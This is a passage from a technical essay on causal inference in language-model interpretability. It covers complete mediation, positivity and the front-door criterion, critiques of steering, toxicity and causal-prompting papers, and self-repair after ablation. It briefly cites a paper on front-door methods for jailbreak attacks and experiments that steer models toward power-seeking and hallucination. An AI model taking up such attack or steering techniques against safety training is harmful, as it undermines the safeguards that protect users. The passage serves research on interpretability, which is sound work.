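Qasim and colleagues also tested this by intervention. They copied the stream at one layer from a run on one task into a run on another, then compared the second run's next-token probabilities with the first run's. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was zero at every layer. Their models had between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, but size should not matter because the result follows from the architecture.

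When a model writes a long answer, it saves time by caching some results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Qasim and colleagues show that the stream contains all the information needed to recompute them, so the cache does not give the prompt's content a second channel. Each of six models generated the same 30 tokens with and without the cache. In layers that look back only over a limited window of tokens, rebuilding the keys also requires each token's place in the window, but this is information about position, not about the prompt's content. The cache does matter to a researcher who patches only the newest token's state, because the stored results for earlier tokens then let information bypass the patch.

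The guarantee depends on where one cuts the network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that the cut must come after the block's output is added to the residual stream. If the cut went through the block alone, information could bypass it through the skip connection.

Some recent designs break the simple form of this guarantee. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes attention residuals, in which each layer's input is a weighted average of the outputs of all earlier layers. Layer 20 can receive layer 3's output directly, so the input to layer 10 no longer separates the prompt from the model's output. A complete mediator would also have to include all the stored layer outputs. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that stores only one sum for every four transformer layers. A complete mediator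 in that model would consist of the token vectors, the stored sums and the unfinished sum of the current group.

### Why the guarantee says little about mechanism

A whole layer mediates the prompt's entire effect on the output because it retains all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, a standard decoder-only transformer gives any two different prompts different states at the last token. Ordinary training preserves this property. Exceptions require contrived conditions, such as two words with identical vectors or a deliberate loss of precision. Billions of comparisons in six models found no two prompts with the same state. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations.

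The state of a whole layer therefore contains the same information as the prompt. In the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, that state consists of 2,560 numbers per token, or 256,000 for a 100-token prompt. Saying that these numbers carry the prompt's whole effect on the output explains about as much as saying that the output depends on the prompt.

Li and colleagues call a representation causally complete if it is a simple function of the layer's state and still determines the output. They think such representations may be achievable for networks trained on synthetic tasks such as modular addition, but unlikely for something like ChatGPT. As an example of a weaker result, they cite a neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews. When researchers set its value to one or zero, the network wrote positive or negative text accordingly. The neuron controlled sentiment but did not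 determine the next character, so it was at best a mediator for one aspect of the output.

### Every smaller component has a bypass

As soon as the mediator is smaller than the whole layer, something is left over that can carry the prompt's effect:

| Proposed mediator | What can carry the effect around it |
|---|---|
| The stream at one position | Later heads that read other positions |
| An attention head | The skip connection and the other heads in its layer |
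| A neuron | The skip connection and the other neurons in its MLP |
| A direction in the stream | The rest of the stream at that position, and other positions |

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) argue that, for attention heads and similar components, the skip connection carries information from earlier components to later ones around whatever activation a researcher patches. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that a component's output can influence any later component, not just those in the next layer. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a list of features, adds another bypass through the part of the activation it fails to capture.

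A single position can be a complete mediator at either end of the network. Suppose two prompts differ in one token, such as the name of a landmark. Before the first layer, only that token's vector differs, so it carries the whole effect. After the last layer, the final position carries the whole effect because the prediction is computed from it alone. In between, attention heads may have copied the landmark to only some positions. If a researcher patches the final position at a middle layer, later heads can still read the original landmark from its own position in the prompt.

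Nikolaou and colleagues compared last-token states at every layer of several GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models and found that different prompts always produced clearly distinguishable states. The last token's state halfway through the network can therefore identify the entire prompt, even though only part of the prompt's effect passes through it.

The architecture shows that a bypass exists, but how much it contributes to a particular behaviour depends on the trained weights. Training could make the bypass irrelevant, so a paper may be right to claim that one head accounts for nearly all of the behaviour. Only measurements on the trained network can support such a claim.

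### The prompt as a common cause

In studies of people, researchers worry about confounding mostly because of influences they didn't record. The mediator in a network may still be confounded even though the network has no such influences, since in Asiaee's description all variation comes from the input.

The conclusion does not follow, because the prompt affects both the mediator and its bypass. This creates a path from the mediator back to the prompt and then forward through the bypass to the output. Within the network, the common cause is the residual stream just before the component, which feeds the component and also carries information around it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this a "recanting witness", a term from causal inference for a variable that lies both on the path under study and on a route around the mediator.

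Whether such a path violates the front-door criterion depends on how the researcher defines X. The third condition requires only that holding X fixed blocks every back-door path from M to Y. If X is the complete prompt, holding it fixed blocks them all, but it also fixes M, leaving no variation in M to compare. If X is one property of the prompt, such as which landmark it names, M can vary while X stays the same. But the rest of the prompt causes that variation and can also affect the output through the bypass.

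The resulting correlations can be strong and misleading. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons on a given text. The reports correlated well with the true values on text the models had not seen. Tang and colleagues then replaced the neuron's activation with a random value during the run and had the models report the activation again. The correlation was still as high as 0.86 for neurons in early layers and near the question, but it fell to chance for neurons in late layers and away from the end of the text.

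In those cases, the model computed its report from other activations that the text also influenced. When training included examples with hand-set values, the reports followed the neuron much better. Training therefore changed which activations the model used for its report, even though both versions performed well on ordinary text.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* found a similar gap in a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time.

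In this 2025 paper, two of the network's 20 internal values closely tracked a running count. Swapping both values between runs should have transferred the count, but the network behaved as if it had the other run's count only about 40% of the time. The errors showed no pattern, such as being off by one.

The same problem affects probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept from activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

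Setting the activation M by hand removes this confounding, because M no longer depends on the prompt. The bypass keeps the value that the current prompt gives it, so any change in the output must come from M. The size of the change may still depend on the bypass's value, because later layers can combine the two nonlinearly.

### A toy network with two routes

A network with four variables is enough to show the difference between observing and intervening. The prompt X is 0 or 1. The proposed mediator M copies it, and so does the bypass B. The output is:

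$$Y = 0.6M + 0.4B$$

| Run | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X=0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X=1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| X=0, with M set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| X=1, with M set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Across ordinary prompts, Y rises by 1.0 when M goes from 0 to 1. Setting M directly raises Y by only 0.6, from 0 to 0.6 if X=0 and from 0.4 to 1.0 if X=1. Changing X while holding M fixed moves Y by 0.4. So mediation is incomplete and X confounds the effect of M on Y, even though M contains all the information about X.

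Someone with only the first two rows could not discover this, because any network of the form Y = wM + (1 − w)B produces them, from w = 1, where mediation is complete, to w = 0, where M has no effect on Y. More prompts would not help, since they would only repeat the same two combinations.

The front-door formula has the same problem. M=1 never occurs with X=0, so positivity fails and the formula cannot be computed. An analyst could leave out the control for X, as Bellemare and Bloem did with the Malian farmers, and would get 1.0. This is the correct total effect of X, because nothing confounds X and Y in this network. But researchers usually want to know how much of that effect M carries, and 1.0 is the wrong answer to that question.

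Intervening adds the rows missing from the table. The new combinations cause no difficulty in a network this simple. In a language model, later layers may never have received such combinations during training, so fixing the failure of positivity this way raises the concern about unnatural activations.

### Why more data does not restore positivity

In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) distinguish two reasons a combination can be missing from a dataset. It may be possible but absent by chance, in which case a larger sample can help, or it may be impossible, so that no sample will contain it. The data look the same either way, so an epidemiologist needs outside knowledge to tell which it is. In one of their tables, for example, all 15 people of a certain kind received the treatment, which is consistent with both explanations. For a network, we know the combination is impossible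 because the weights prevent it.

Zivich and colleagues list three remedies for an impossible combination: restricting the population to cases where all the needed combinations occur, asking for a different quantity, or assuming a statistical model to cover the missing combinations. The first two require some part of the population where positivity holds, and the toy network has none. A model does not help there either, because even if the analyst knows that Y is a weighted sum of M and B, the weights remain unknown when the two always move together.

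Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021), in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, study the general form of this problem, in which the confounder is a function of the treatment. In genetics, for example, researchers estimate people's ancestry from the same genetic variants whose effects they want to measure. Positivity fails even though every confounder is observed, and infinitely many ways of dividing the effect between treatment and confounder fit the data equally well.

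They prove that one can still recover the effect under an extra condition, which roughly requires that the outcome not respond to the treatment in the direction that changes the confounder. This condition can be reasonable when background knowledge supports it, but in the toy network, where B is a copy of M, it would mean assuming that M has no effect of its own, when M's effect is what we are trying to estimate.

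### What coarser variables and sampled text can restore

If exact activations occur with only one prompt, we can describe prompts and activations less exactly, since many prompts share a topic and many activations count as "high". Puli and colleagues formalize this idea as functional interventions. For example, one can estimate the effect of the total dose of a drug rather than the effect of each separate dose. The confounder must be known, and the total dose must vary among cases with the same value of the confounder.

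But the question becomes vaguer, because many different schedules of doses can produce the same total, and the estimate averages over the schedules that occur in the data. Likewise, the estimated effect of a "high" activation would average over all the states in which that activation is naturally high.

Confounding can also return. Suppose that in the toy network, M copies X in 80% of prompts. In another 10%, a detail of the wording forces M to 1, and in the last 10%, a different detail forces it to 0. These details are independent of X. An analyst who records X but not the wording now sees every combination of M and X.

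If the wording affects only M, B still copies X. Comparing prompts with the same X gives 0.6, the true effect of M. The front-door formula multiplies this by 0.8, the amount by which X raises the chance that M=1, and gives 0.48. The true total effect is 0.88, which includes 0.4 through B that the formula leaves out.

If the wording forces B to the same value as M, then B equals M in every prompt, and the comparison gives 1.0 for the effect of M. The front-door formula gives 0.8, which is now the correct total effect because both of its assumptions fail and the errors cancel. An analyst who checked the total against an experiment on prompts would find perfect agreement and still be wrong about M. The second version is more realistic, since any information about the wording that reaches a component through the residual stream is also available to its bypass.

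Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, used this approach to find which MLPs in two small language models were responsible for toxic answers. Some topics, such as politics, attract toxic language, so an MLP that responds to politics might look responsible for toxicity. They sorted the prompts into three topics and reweighted the data to remove the association between prompt and topic. Responsibility for toxicity then appeared to be spread over more MLPs.

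Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that positivity may fail because prompts determine activations. To make it more plausible, they compressed the prompts from 768 dimensions to 25 and the activations from 1,536 or more to 25. The compressed activations can overlap between prompts, but differences that the compression discards can still affect the output. Three topics also leave a lot of wording uncontrolled, and the rate of toxic answers differed between topics by only about two percentage points in one model and one point in the other. They left it to later work to switch off the MLPs they had identified and see whether toxicity fell, so the corrected results have no experimental benchmark.

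Sampling provides another kind of variation, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its computed probabilities and so can answer the same prompt differently. Suppose a researcher treats the first sentence of an answer as the mediator and the rest as the outcome. For a given prompt, the first sentence varies only by chance, much as treatment does in a randomised experiment. This removes the confounding and can restore positivity, at least for first sentences that are reasonably likely under every prompt being compared.

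But the mediator is now a piece of text, and mediation is probably incomplete because the model can still attend to the prompt while it writes the rest. Activations from before the first sampled token do not vary. Later activations do, but the sampled text is a common cause of each activation and its bypass, just as the prompt was.

### What determinism does for identification

Determinism can make a causal effect easier to identify. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, study causal graphs in which some variables are fully determined by their parents, the variables with arrows into them. In one example, a hidden variable B prevents analysts from identifying the effect of X on Y. If an observed variable A fully determines B, controlling for A also controls for B, and the effect becomes identifiable even if analysts don't know the rule that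 connects A and B.

The prompt determines every activation in a network, so recording the complete prompt controls for all of them at once. Positivity is again the problem, because controlling for the prompt requires different activations to occur with the same prompt, which a deterministic network rules out. Chen and Darwiche prove that without some positivity requirement, a treatment's effect on anything downstream of it is not identifiable. They also point out that such requirements can contradict determinism.

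Determinism no longer helps identify causal effects if a researcher records only part of the prompt. If they record only the topic, for example, the rest of the prompt becomes a hidden parent of the activations. Chen and Darwiche prove that when every deterministic variable has at least one hidden parent, determinism makes no additional effects identifiable.

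## What do papers that assume such a graph offer in its support?

Most papers that assume complete mediation or an unconfounded mediator defend this by citing the network's architecture or by showing that a method based on the assumption works well. But the architecture guarantees complete mediation only for a whole layer, and a method can work well even if the graph behind it is wrong. The most detailed defence comes from a 2026 paper on steering language models, which gives a causal graph, a theorem and a list of conditions.

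### A causal graph for steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The BiPO method learns this vector from pairs of answers, one with the behaviour and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the model favour the answer with the behaviour, and subtracting it makes the model favour the other. In Llama-2-7b, the vector has 4,096 entries, one for each dimension of the stream.

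Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* that only a small share of these dimensions carries any given behaviour, so changing all of them causes side effects. Their version also learns a mask that sets some of the vector's entries to zero.

They justify this with the graph X → H → Y, in which X is the input, H is the state of one layer and Y is the output. The graph has no other variables or arrows. Their theorem gives the effect of adding a steering vector δ to the layer's state h:

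$$P(Y \mid do(H = h+\delta)) = \sum_{h'} P(Y \mid H = h+\delta, X = x)\, P(H = h' \mid X = x)$$

Here h′ runs over the states the layer might naturally have. The theorem has three conditions:

- No unmeasured confounder links H and Y.
- X blocks every back-door path from H to Y.
- Every relevant value of H has a positive probability given X, which is positivity.

Doan and colleagues call this the front-door formula, but the front-door criterion is for cases in which a hidden common cause links X and Y. Their graph as drawn has no confounding, so ordinary conditional probabilities already equal the causal effects.

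The sum is not the front-door formula either. Since h′ appears only in the second factor, we can move the first factor outside the sum. The probabilities that remain add up to 1, which leaves:

$$P(Y \mid do(H = h+\delta)) = P(Y \mid H = h+\delta, X = x)$$

This equation only restates that H is unconfounded. Pearl's formula removes the influence of a hidden common cause by averaging over all values of the cause, but the theorem keeps the prompt fixed and has no such average.

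### Do the theorem's conditions hold?

According to Doan and colleagues, no confounder links H and Y because the weights of the later layers are fixed. Fixed weights can't be the reason, since the toy network in the previous section also had them and the prompt still confounded the effect of M. A whole layer is protected from confounding because no information can bypass it. This holds only if the layer's state includes every token position, but their definition makes the output depend on the state at one position, which later attention heads can bypass.

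Positivity fails here, as it does in any deterministic network, because a given prompt produces exactly one state h. The state h + δ therefore never occurs with that prompt unless δ is zero. The proof nevertheless cites the fact that the early layers are a "deterministic, smooth function" as evidence for positivity.

These mistakes do little harm to the steering method because it doesn't rely on the theorem. Doan and colleagues add the vector and run the remaining layers, which is a direct intervention and needs no identification assumptions.

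The step from the whole layer to the mask is a more serious problem, because the architecture guarantees complete mediation for the whole layer H, but the method edits only some of H's dimensions. Doan and colleagues say the formula still applies if the mask includes every dimension that carries the behaviour. They call this condition the sparse mediation hypothesis, and it amounts to assuming complete mediation for the mask. To support it, they cite earlier work on how parts of networks specialise and represent information sparsely.

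They also divide the effect of steering into a natural indirect effect through the mediating dimensions and a natural direct effect through the others. Their graph has no arrow from X to Y, so the natural direct effect in it is zero. The division makes sense only in a more detailed graph with separate variables for the masked-in and masked-out dimensions, where X can affect Y through the masked-out dimensions without going through the masked-in ones.

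### What the 94.3% figure measures

Doan and colleagues treat their experiments as direct evidence for the hypothesis. They steered two models with 7 billion parameters and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 4, where 4 means that the behaviour is strongest. The average scores at their highest steering strength were:

| Behaviour | Full vector | Masked vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
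| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 |

The masks therefore weaken steering only slightly. According to the abstract, masked steering keeps 97–100% of the full vector's effectiveness, but that percentage compares raw scores on a scale that starts at 1, not the changes that steering caused.

The abstract also says that the masks use only 10–30% of the dimensions, but those were the training targets. In a comparison on power-seeking, masks trained with targets of 30%, 20% and 10% used 34%, 32% and 32% of the dimensions. Masks for hallucination used more than 40%.

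The scores show that steering a subset of dimensions can produce a behaviour, but not that prompts normally produce it through those dimensions. Doan and colleagues also give no steering scores for a random mask of the same size with a vector trained to fit it, so we can't tell how much the choice of dimensions matters.

Doan and colleagues tested a mask for power-seeking that kept 1,092 of the 4,096 dimensions (26.7%). They added the masked vector at layer 15 of Llama-2-7b and report that the dimensions in the mask captured 94.3% of the resulting change in activations at layer 16.

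This figure shows where the edit acts, not what mediates normal behaviour. Layer 16 adds its output to the stream it receives, so the edit remains in the dimensions where the researchers put it. Even an arbitrary mask would capture much of the change from a vector added through it. The calculation also doesn't vary the prompt or use the model's output, so it can't show how much of a prompt's effect on power-seeking passes through the mask.

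As a baseline, Doan and colleagues measured how much of the same change a random 26.7% of dimensions captured. They found 51.2%, which they describe as proportional to size. If "capture" meant a share of the total, a random subset should have captured about 26.7%. The result looks more like a ratio of vector lengths, since the square root of 0.267 is about 0.52.

We can calculate the plain share from the average changes they report, which were 0.0381 inside the mask and 0.0174 across all dimensions:

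$$\frac{1{,}092 \times 0.0381}{4{,}096 \times 0.0174} \approx 0.58$$

By this measure, one layer after the steering edit, 42% of the absolute change had already spread to dimensions that the mask was supposed to leave alone.

To test the hypothesis, one could swap only the masked-in dimensions between a run on a prompt that produces power-seeking and a run on one that doesn't. If those dimensions fully mediate the behaviour, this should swap the behaviour too, and swapping only the other dimensions should leave it unchanged.

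### Conversation topic as a confounder

Fotouhi and colleagues, whose study of toxic answers was discussed in the previous section, try to adjust for a confounder. In their graph, this is the topic of the conversation, which affects both the question and the toxicity of the answer. The question affects the answer through the MLP under study and the rest of the network.

Two models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, completed prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's answers and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic.

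To estimate how much of the prompt's effect passes through an MLP, the researchers compared each prompt that got a toxic answer with 200 randomly chosen prompts. They used a statistical model to estimate how well the recorded activation fitted each of the 200 prompts, and used these estimates to weight the toxic answer in the average. The method requires only one ordinary run per prompt and doesn't change any activations.

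The finding that toxicity is less localised after adjusting for topic comes from a plot of the estimated effect for each MLP. The adjustment made the curves flatter, especially for Bloomz.

The study defined its three topics by running a clustering algorithm on numerical summaries of the prompts. The topic is therefore a rough description of the prompt, not a separate cause behind it. Because the model receives only the prompt, the topic can affect the answer only through the prompt. The arrow from topic to answer must therefore represent information that travels from the prompt through the rest of the network.

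Comparing prompts on the same topic therefore removes only part of the confounding that this bypass causes, and the positivity problem that Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge may remain.

They present the method as an improvement on activation patching, which they say leaves the topic's influence in place. But patching sets the activation directly, so the topic can't confound its effect on the output. A patch can still mix topic with toxicity. If the clean prompt is a rude remark about politics and the corrupted prompt is a polite one about cooking, the patched activation carries information about both differences. Researchers can avoid this by choosing pairs of prompts on the same topic.

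Fotouhi and colleagues left to later work an ablation that could test whether adjusting for topic improves the estimates. If it does, the adjusted estimates should more accurately predict how much toxicity falls when researchers switch off each MLP. Without that test, we know only that the adjustment changes the estimates, not whether it makes them more accurate.

### Training as a hidden common cause

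Some papers' graphs do include the hidden common cause that the front-door criterion is meant to handle. In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute it to biases that a model learned in training. Their mediator is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, rather than an activation.

The method applies the front-door formula by sampling several chains of thought for a prompt and grouping similar ones. The size of each group gives the probability of that kind of reasoning. The method then adds selected worked examples to the prompt as a rough substitute for averaging over all prompts.

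The formula requires that the hidden bias not affect the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore this link to make their graph fit the criterion. They defend the choice by noting that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong at the last step.

But they also describe the hidden cause as a latent concept or an implicit result that the model follows instead of its written reasoning. Such a result could easily shape the written reasoning too. It would also let the prompt influence the answer without going through the written reasoning, so the reasoning would not fully mediate the prompt's effect. The method performed well on seven datasets, but sampling several chains of thought and adding well-chosen examples may improve results even if the graph is wrong.

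*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) uses a similar graph, with the model's internal biases as the hidden confounder and a short reasoning sketch as the mediator. The graph also includes external knowledge that influences both the question and the sketch, so the paper uses a conditional version of the front-door formula.

*Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) likewise assumes a front-door graph, with the effect of safety training as the hidden confounder.

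A harmless habit such as politeness illustrates the problem with graphs of this kind. If training has made a model polite, the habit is stored in the weights, which are the same for every prompt. Because the habit doesn't vary, it can't be a common cause of differences between prompts and differences between outputs. An arrow from the habit to the prompt would also mean that training influenced what the user typed.

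Prompts do differ in how strongly they activate the politeness habit. A formal letter might activate it more than a joke. The arrows then run from the prompt to the politeness activation and on to the output, so politeness is a second route from prompt to output and does not confound their relationship.

A second route from the prompt to the output calls for a different analysis. Nothing confounds the prompt and the output, so researchers can measure the prompt's total effect by changing the prompt. Applying the front-door formula to another mediator would leave out any effect that passes through politeness. In the toy network with varied wording, this kind of omission produced an estimate of 0.48 when the true total effect was 0.88.

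Training can be a common cause of later prompts and answers in a study that pools conversations with several models. A polite model's earlier replies become part of those prompts, and the same weights shape its next answer. But researchers know which model produced each conversation, so they can control for the model.

### Papers that rely on interventions

Other papers present a causal graph and then intervene in ways that make much of it unnecessary. In *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2024) say the front-door criterion inspired their work on false answers. They describe it as requiring cause and outcome to be independent once the mediator is known. A hidden common cause would keep the two associated even then, so this requirement excludes the situation Pearl designed the criterion for.

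One paper assumes a graph with no hidden common cause. The graph divides a model's internal content into truthful and hallucinated parts, which both feed into the output. The experiments treat attention layers as the hallucinated part and set the output of one layer at a time to zero. Disabling layer 3 of LLaMA 2-7B-Chat raised accuracy by about 2 percent on TruthfulQA, a test with 817 questions, but disabling some middle layers made hallucination worse.

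These are ordinary ablation results that use no front-door calculation. They don't support the division in the graph, because switching off a whole attention layer removes its truthful content along with any hallucinated content. A gain of 2 percentage points on TruthfulQA would be about 16 questions, so the best result from trying many layers may be partly luck.

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about medical images. Misleading text can make such a model abandon a correct reading of the image. The paper's graph includes a hidden variable that affects both the attention heads and the output. Its examples of this variable include word overlap and visual ambiguity, which are properties of the text and image that researchers can inspect.

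To remove the confounding, Zhu and colleagues pair each misleading prompt with a version that has the same image and question but no misleading text. They then copy activations from the run without the misleading text into the run with it. This intervention overrides the usual causes of the activation, so it works whether or not the graph has the right confounders.

They also ablated individual heads and selected those whose removal reduced the influence of misleading text but barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. Fewer than 1% of heads qualified. In the models they tested, their interventions lowered the rate of following the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but it doesn't establish that they account for the whole effect.

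Zhu and colleagues also assume that zeroing one head does not make the others compensate, because the heads' outputs are added together. This is true of heads in the same layer, which compute their outputs in parallel, but heads in later layers read the altered residual stream and may respond to it.

### A network built to satisfy the assumptions

Researchers can also design a network so that complete mediation holds. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) freeze the weights of an existing network and pass its last internal layer through a new set of concept vectors. A final attention head computes the output from these vectors alone. In an aircraft simulator, for example, four vectors represent the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive".

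The input can affect the output only through the concept vectors. An appendix lists the identification assumptions and proves that the mediator is unconfounded. Once all the concept vectors are set, the output can vary only because of random noise in the final head, which the proof assumes is independent of everything earlier in the network.

The guarantee applies to all the concept vectors together. When a researcher studies "climb" on its own, the other three vectors act as a bypass around it. Even setting one vector to zero changes how the head uses the others, because the zeroed vector contributes no content but still receives some attention, so the weights on the other vectors change by a common factor.

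The design does not guarantee positivity. For evaluation, Rountree and colleagues take replacement concept vectors from similar test inputs, and use the nearest available input when none is within a set distance. Their claims also apply only to the new network, which they trained to imitate expert outputs, and not to how the original network produced its own outputs.

### How often papers state their assumptions

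In 2026, researchers audited ten papers on the inner workings of neural networks and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. They chose the papers to cover four kinds of method, and one person did the coding. Even if they had chosen the papers at random, finding no such section in ten would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one.

Two human coders then covered 30 papers for the audit. They recorded what kind of claim each paper made, whether it disclosed its assumptions, whether its claims were falsifiable, and whether it used a validation score in place of an argument for identification. For example, a paper might report that a patch had a large effect without considering whether the effect passed through other pathways.

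Again, neither coder found a section on identification assumptions in any paper. The number of papers that used validation in place of identification depended on how the researchers settled disagreements between the coders. It was 19 out of 30 when they chose the code more favourable to the paper, and 26 when they chose the less favourable one. Agreement between the coders was:

| Question | Same code | Cohen's kappa |
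|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the paper make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does it disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Are its claims falsifiable? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does validation replace identification? | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means the coders agreed no more often than expected by chance and 1 means they agreed perfectly. They agreed least about disclosure, the question most relevant here.

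The coders of the 30 papers also read only abstracts and basic details of each paper's method. An abstract can't show whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the result of 0 out of 30 adds little to the 0 out of 10. Abstracts support the finding about validation better, because they usually report a paper's main claim and its evidence. By the more favourable count, the problem appeared in all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. The researchers suggest that published warnings about misleading patching results have made authors in that area more careful.

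A probe's accuracy is another score of this kind. *Position* (2026) explains that this accuracy doesn't show how the model's output would change if someone altered the activation.

The audit proposes a disclosure template under which authors would list all their assumptions and test at least one. A list alone would not be enough, because Doan and colleagues state positivity as a condition of their theorem, but their network violates it.

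## What happens when other parts compensate for an ablated one?

When researchers ablate a component of a language model, later components often change what they contribute, and the behaviour partly recovers. This effect, called self-repair, makes ablations hard to interpret, because a small change in the output can mean either that the component did little or that other components made up for its loss. Zhu and colleagues, for example, had to assume that zeroing one attention head would not make the others compensate.

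Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, not counting its effects through later components. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by 2. If the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair has made up the other 1.5, and someone relying on the ablation alone would estimate the head's direct contribution at a quarter of its actual size.

### The indirect object identification circuit

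The first documented case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification (IOI). They scored the model by subtracting the other name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

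A simple rule solves the task: find all the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Working backwards from the logits with path patching, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together carry out something like this rule:

| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, just after the first "John", that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
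| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are ablated |

Wang et al. discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each one's output with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. The model's margin for the right name over the other name fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads writing the right name to the output, and they labelled the eight most influential ones backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the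 eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others attended to both names equally or mostly to the repeated name, "John".

The name movers make the largest direct contributions to the right answer in the intact model, but this knockout alone would suggest that they hardly matter.

Backup heads also make it harder to tell whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model always has a similar effect. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the normal behaviour about as well as the full 26-head circuit, but it did much worse than the whole model once the name movers were removed from both. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which a search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, or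 87% of the original margin.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to build in spare capacity.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured how much each attention layer and MLP contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements, and measured all the contributions again.

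For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the logit of the top answer by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of input. McGrath and colleagues traced the smaller drop to two changes. A later attention layer often contributed more than before (the Hydra effect), as layer 20 did when they ablated layer 18. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

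The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it could still encourage self-repair in models that use it.

McGrath and colleagues described two toy mechanisms that hide an ablation. In one, a later component always contributes the negative of whatever the first contributes, so the two sum to zero with or without the ablation. In the other, a later component contributes nothing while the first is intact, but supplies the missing amount when the first is ablated. Much of the later dispute is about which mechanism better describes real networks.

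### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained one of the negative heads in GPT-2 small, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

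Copy suppression produces self-repair without any spare component. If a researcher ablates the heads that predict the repeated word, head 10.7 no longer has a prediction to suppress, so it stops lowering that word's logit. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers in the IOI task, the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes raise the margin.

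### Self-repair on ordinary text

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow tests. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, usually a million tokens. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, because a typical head is useful only occasionally.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, and ablating a head still did some harm on average. It was also noisy. For a single head, the repair could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, so that ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clean explanation was unlikely and measured two mechanisms.

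One is the final layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔC is the change in the head's direct contribution, then without any other response:

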